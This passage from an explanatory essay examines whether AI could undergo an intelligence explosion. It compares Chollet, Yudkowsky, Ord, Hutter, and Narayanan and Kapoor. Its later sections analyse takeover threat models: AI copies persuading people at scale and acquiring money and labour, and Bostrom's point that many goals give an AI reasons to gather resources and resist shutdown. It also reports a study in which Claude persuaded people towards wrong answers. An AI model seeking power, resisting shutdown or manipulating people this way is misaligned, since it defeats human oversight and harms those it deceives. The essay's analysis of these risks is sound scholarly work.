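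Chollet argues that inventions come from civilisation as a whole. He expects billions of people with books, computers and institutions to produce the first superhuman AI together, and he thinks that AI will be no more able to build a better one alone than any of us is. Yudkowsky says this assumes that a single agent can never get much further than civilisation has, and that chess computers disproved this assumption. He adds that in 1999 the world champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online with the help of four chess masters. The game shows that large groups of people combine their abilities inefficiently, and machines might do this better. But Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, so his win isn't evidence that he could do without civilisation.

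Finally, Chollet points out that feedback loops are common. Robots help to make better robots, and investors earn money that they can invest. He says none of these loops explodes, because other parts of the system hold them back. He also says science advances at a steady pace despite ever more effort, and that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous half-century. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, but blames bureaucracy and the need to educate every new scientist from scratch. He expects bottlenecks to reduce the gains without removing them, so researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might make progress fifty times as fast.

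Chollet also claims that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially. Yudkowsky refutes this by pointing to the world economy, which has grown exponentially. But it grows by only a few percent a year, so it offers little support for an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky replies that many of these arguments would also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, who likewise depend on their bodies and environment. The reply is strong, but human history partly supports Chollet. People with brains much like ours lived for more than 100,000 years before anyone built a rocket. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. Human intelligence has changed little while techne has grown enormously. Chimpanzees had just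 as long and accumulated far less, so a better brain was necessary, but most of the results came long after that brain evolved. It is still unclear how quickly a mind better than ours could accumulate what it needs.

### Chollet's later position

Chollet repeats his argument in an undated interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*. He accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

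François Chollet has become more optimistic about AI itself. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in 2026, the best models scored below 1%, and he said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. That rise came within six months. He predicts AGI by about 2030, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatic summary of a 2026 interview and so not a very reliable source. The Decoder reports that his laboratory, Ndea, aims to build an AI that improves itself through experience and speeds up science.

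None of this contradicts the essay. Chollet argued that self-improvement would not lead to an intelligence explosion, but he did not deny that machines could improve themselves or become very capable.

### Problems that yield little to more thinking

Some problems would remain hard even for a perfect reasoner. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days. If meteorologists made their measurements a thousand times more precise, the initial errors would be a thousand times smaller. But ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so after 15 days the errors would be about as large as they used to be at the start. A forecast that had been useful for 10 days would now be useful for about 25. Another thousandfold improvement would add only 15 more days.

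The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features of the atmosphere grow much faster than errors in large ones. If he was right, even near-perfect measurements might not extend forecasts beyond a few weeks. A more intelligent forecaster could correct mistakes in the theory but would still need instruments to measure the atmosphere.

Guessing a secret key is another example. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a computer a billion times as fast could search keys only about 30 bits longer in the same time. A superintelligence might find a flaw in the code that let it skip the search, but if there is no flaw, thinking faster helps very little.

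Other agents can also make intelligence useless. Someone who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors will win a third of the rounds on average, however intelligent the opponent is. In chess, even a brilliant player with only a king left can expect to lose to a competent opponent with a king and a queen.

These examples show that limits exist, but not that they protect us. Yudkowsky calls the mistake of assuming they do "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova isn't infinitely hot, he says, but nobody could survive one in a fireproof suit. People can also get round many limits on prediction, as an engineer does by building a roof without being able to forecast rain a month ahead.

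### Six possible ceilings

Ord's full list of ceilings on an intelligence explosion has six entries, including the three mentioned earlier. The last column adds what might raise each one:

| Ceiling | Why progress might stop there | What might raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | A perfect reasoner still needs experiments and can't predict everything | Nothing |
| Resources | The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars | Expansion to other stars |
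| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | A different kind of chip |
| Type of algorithm | The best neural network may be far worse than some other program | A different kind of AI |
| Training data | Recorded data leaves out much of what people know | New measurements and practice |
| Starting system | Flaws in the first AI may halt it before any other ceiling | A different first AI |

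A self-improving system might overcome the limits of its hardware and algorithms by itself, since it is designed to find better ones. Getting more resources is harder. A civilisation that spreads through space at a constant speed fills a volume that grows with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential growth.

Chollet's objection applies most directly to training data, because the information missing from the data is in the surroundings. Ord mentions knowledge that people can't easily put into words and knowledge that depends on context. A nurse, for example, may sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to write down how they can tell.

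Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a lack of data would slow an explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimists' scenario, in which automated researchers discover a way for AI to learn as efficiently as people do. AI would then need only a little real-world data for each new field.

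Such a discovery would raise the ceiling a long way, but nobody knows how hard it is to make. In November 2026, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The comparison leaves out the 17 years those teenagers have already spent learning how objects and people move, but LeCun's reply is fair if superintelligence has to cover tasks in the physical world.

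### Mathematics and laboratory science

The surroundings matter least where a computer can check the answers. One example is FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. According to thezvi's *AI #189*, each solution took an average of three hours of computing on a high-end setting.

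The most famous result came in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that work on Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later.

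Lean can confirm that an argument proves a given statement, but not that the statement is the Riemann Hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out. Two independent tools therefore confirmed that the statement matched the library's own version, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People could then trust the result even though, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted, no human yet fully understood the proof.

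Even here, the surroundings mattered. Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach that built on a 1969 proof of a similar result. The code also relies on Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics that people had spent years writing. But with these in place, Claude could try and discard ideas without waiting for anything outside a computer. When checking takes little effort, it is also easy to generate training data, as with puzzles like those in ARC-AGI.

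Intelligence can speed up laboratory science only so far, because experiments take time. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely explanations of a disease, and each experiment takes a month to give a yes-or-no answer. A researcher who tests the explanations one by one needs about 500 months on average, or 42 years. A better researcher designs each experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations and finishes in ten months. A superintelligence would also need about ten experiments, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities. With ten laboratories, it might run all the experiments at once and finish in a month. More thought could not shorten that month, although it might uncover clues in existing data that made some of the experiments unnecessary.

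In this example, intelligence helps a great deal up to a point and then hardly at all. Real laboratories may still be far from that point. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a protein. After six rounds of experiments, the cost of producing the protein had fallen by 40%. The model could propose new mixtures quickly, but the next round could not start until the reactions had finished.

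Practical skill can be a bottleneck too. In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran a trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory biology tasks. Some could use AI models and others only the internet. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both experiments used models that are now old, so today's might do considerably better.

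AI research falls between mathematics and biology because it is done on computers but may need long training runs. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) stresses that METR's finding of roughly doubled progress at Anthropic applies to "well-specified tasks", and that spending on computing power was growing even faster.

Some people who believe that superintelligence is close have come to agree with part of Chollet's argument. After the Riemann proof, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that intelligence was no longer what kept models from greatly surpassing people in every field. Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Wang thinks the remaining gaps are specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. These are mostly features of a model's surroundings. Wang expects AI to fill the gaps and vastly outperform the best humans, but if he has identified them correctly,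 giving models better access to data and laboratories may help more than making them even more intelligent.

### How an explosion would look from inside and outside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If faster computers speed up the programs and their world by the same factor, the only change the inhabitants notice is that the outside world has slowed down. People outside see the computers getting faster but find it harder and harder to follow what is happening inside.

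Suppose the society runs a million times as fast as ours. If someone outside takes a day to answer a message, the inhabitants wait about 2,700 years. Their own messages might be unreadable to outsiders, because an efficient society would compress its data as much as possible. Hutter points out that perfectly compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decode it.

So insiders might not notice an explosion, and outsiders might see only very fast computers producing noise. The difference in speed also affects what such a society could achieve, because an experiment that takes a month in our world would last more than 80,000 years in theirs. Its mathematics and software could advance enormously in that time, while its medical researchers waited for a single result. Outsiders would experience a break in history only if the society used what it had learned to change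 the outside world.

### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that debates about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people can alter the planet's climate, although their brains hardly differ from those of people who had only stone tools. The difference is knowledge and technology, which now includes AI. They therefore think we should worry less about how intelligent AI systems become and more about how much power people give them. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations have to change how they work and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. This would leave time to restrict what the systems may do, monitor them and build in ways to shut them down.

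They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked people to take a quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human tried to influence their answers. The humans earned bonuses for succeeding, but Claude was more persuasive. When it argued for wrong answers, the people taking the quiz scored worse and earned less money. The sums were small, however, and it is far harder to persuade someone to give up something as important as command of an army.

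The opposing view is that enough intelligence of the right kinds would bring power. Bostrom argues that a system with superhuman skill at research, strategy, persuasion, hacking and making money could use these skills to acquire whatever it lacked. Yudkowsky suggests that a machine that could design proteins to order might build its own biological machinery and no longer need most of the human economy. This example partly assumes its conclusion, since the machine would need a laboratory to make the first proteins and probably many experiments to get them right.

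The case is stronger because AI systems can be copied and run in parallel, as Chan and colleagues emphasise. A gifted human negotiator can talk to only a few people at a time, while a million copies of an equally gifted AI could talk to a million people at once and share what worked. The copies could also plan together, earn money and pay people to do physical work, so the system would not need a body of its own.

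Whether intelligence leads to power depends largely on access. A superintelligence on a computer with no outside connections could do very little unless it persuaded someone to help. But companies let AI agents send email, change software and make payments because this makes the agents more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that power does not follow automatically from intelligence. But the safeguards they propose work only if people keep withholding access when granting it would be profitable, and a more capable system makes that harder.

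### What arguments for catastrophe add

Many arguments that superintelligence could be catastrophic depend on this step from intelligence to power, and so does the break in history that Thorstad describes. People could ignore machines that were highly intelligent but had no power.

A machine that could take control of the world might not want to, so anyone who expects it to do so also needs claims about its goals. Bostrom offers two. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine would not necessarily become kinder as it became more intelligent. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, many different goals give an agent the same reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. For example, an AI that cared only about proving theorems could prove more of them if it had more computers and stayed switched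 on.

Believing in both an intelligence explosion and the power it would bring doesn't commit someone to a view about which goals a particular system will have, or about whether developers can train a superintelligence to accept human control.

Some catastrophes do not require the machine to have dangerous goals. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would give its power to whoever gave it orders. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in AI into a decisive one and severely weaken the checks and balances within and between countries.
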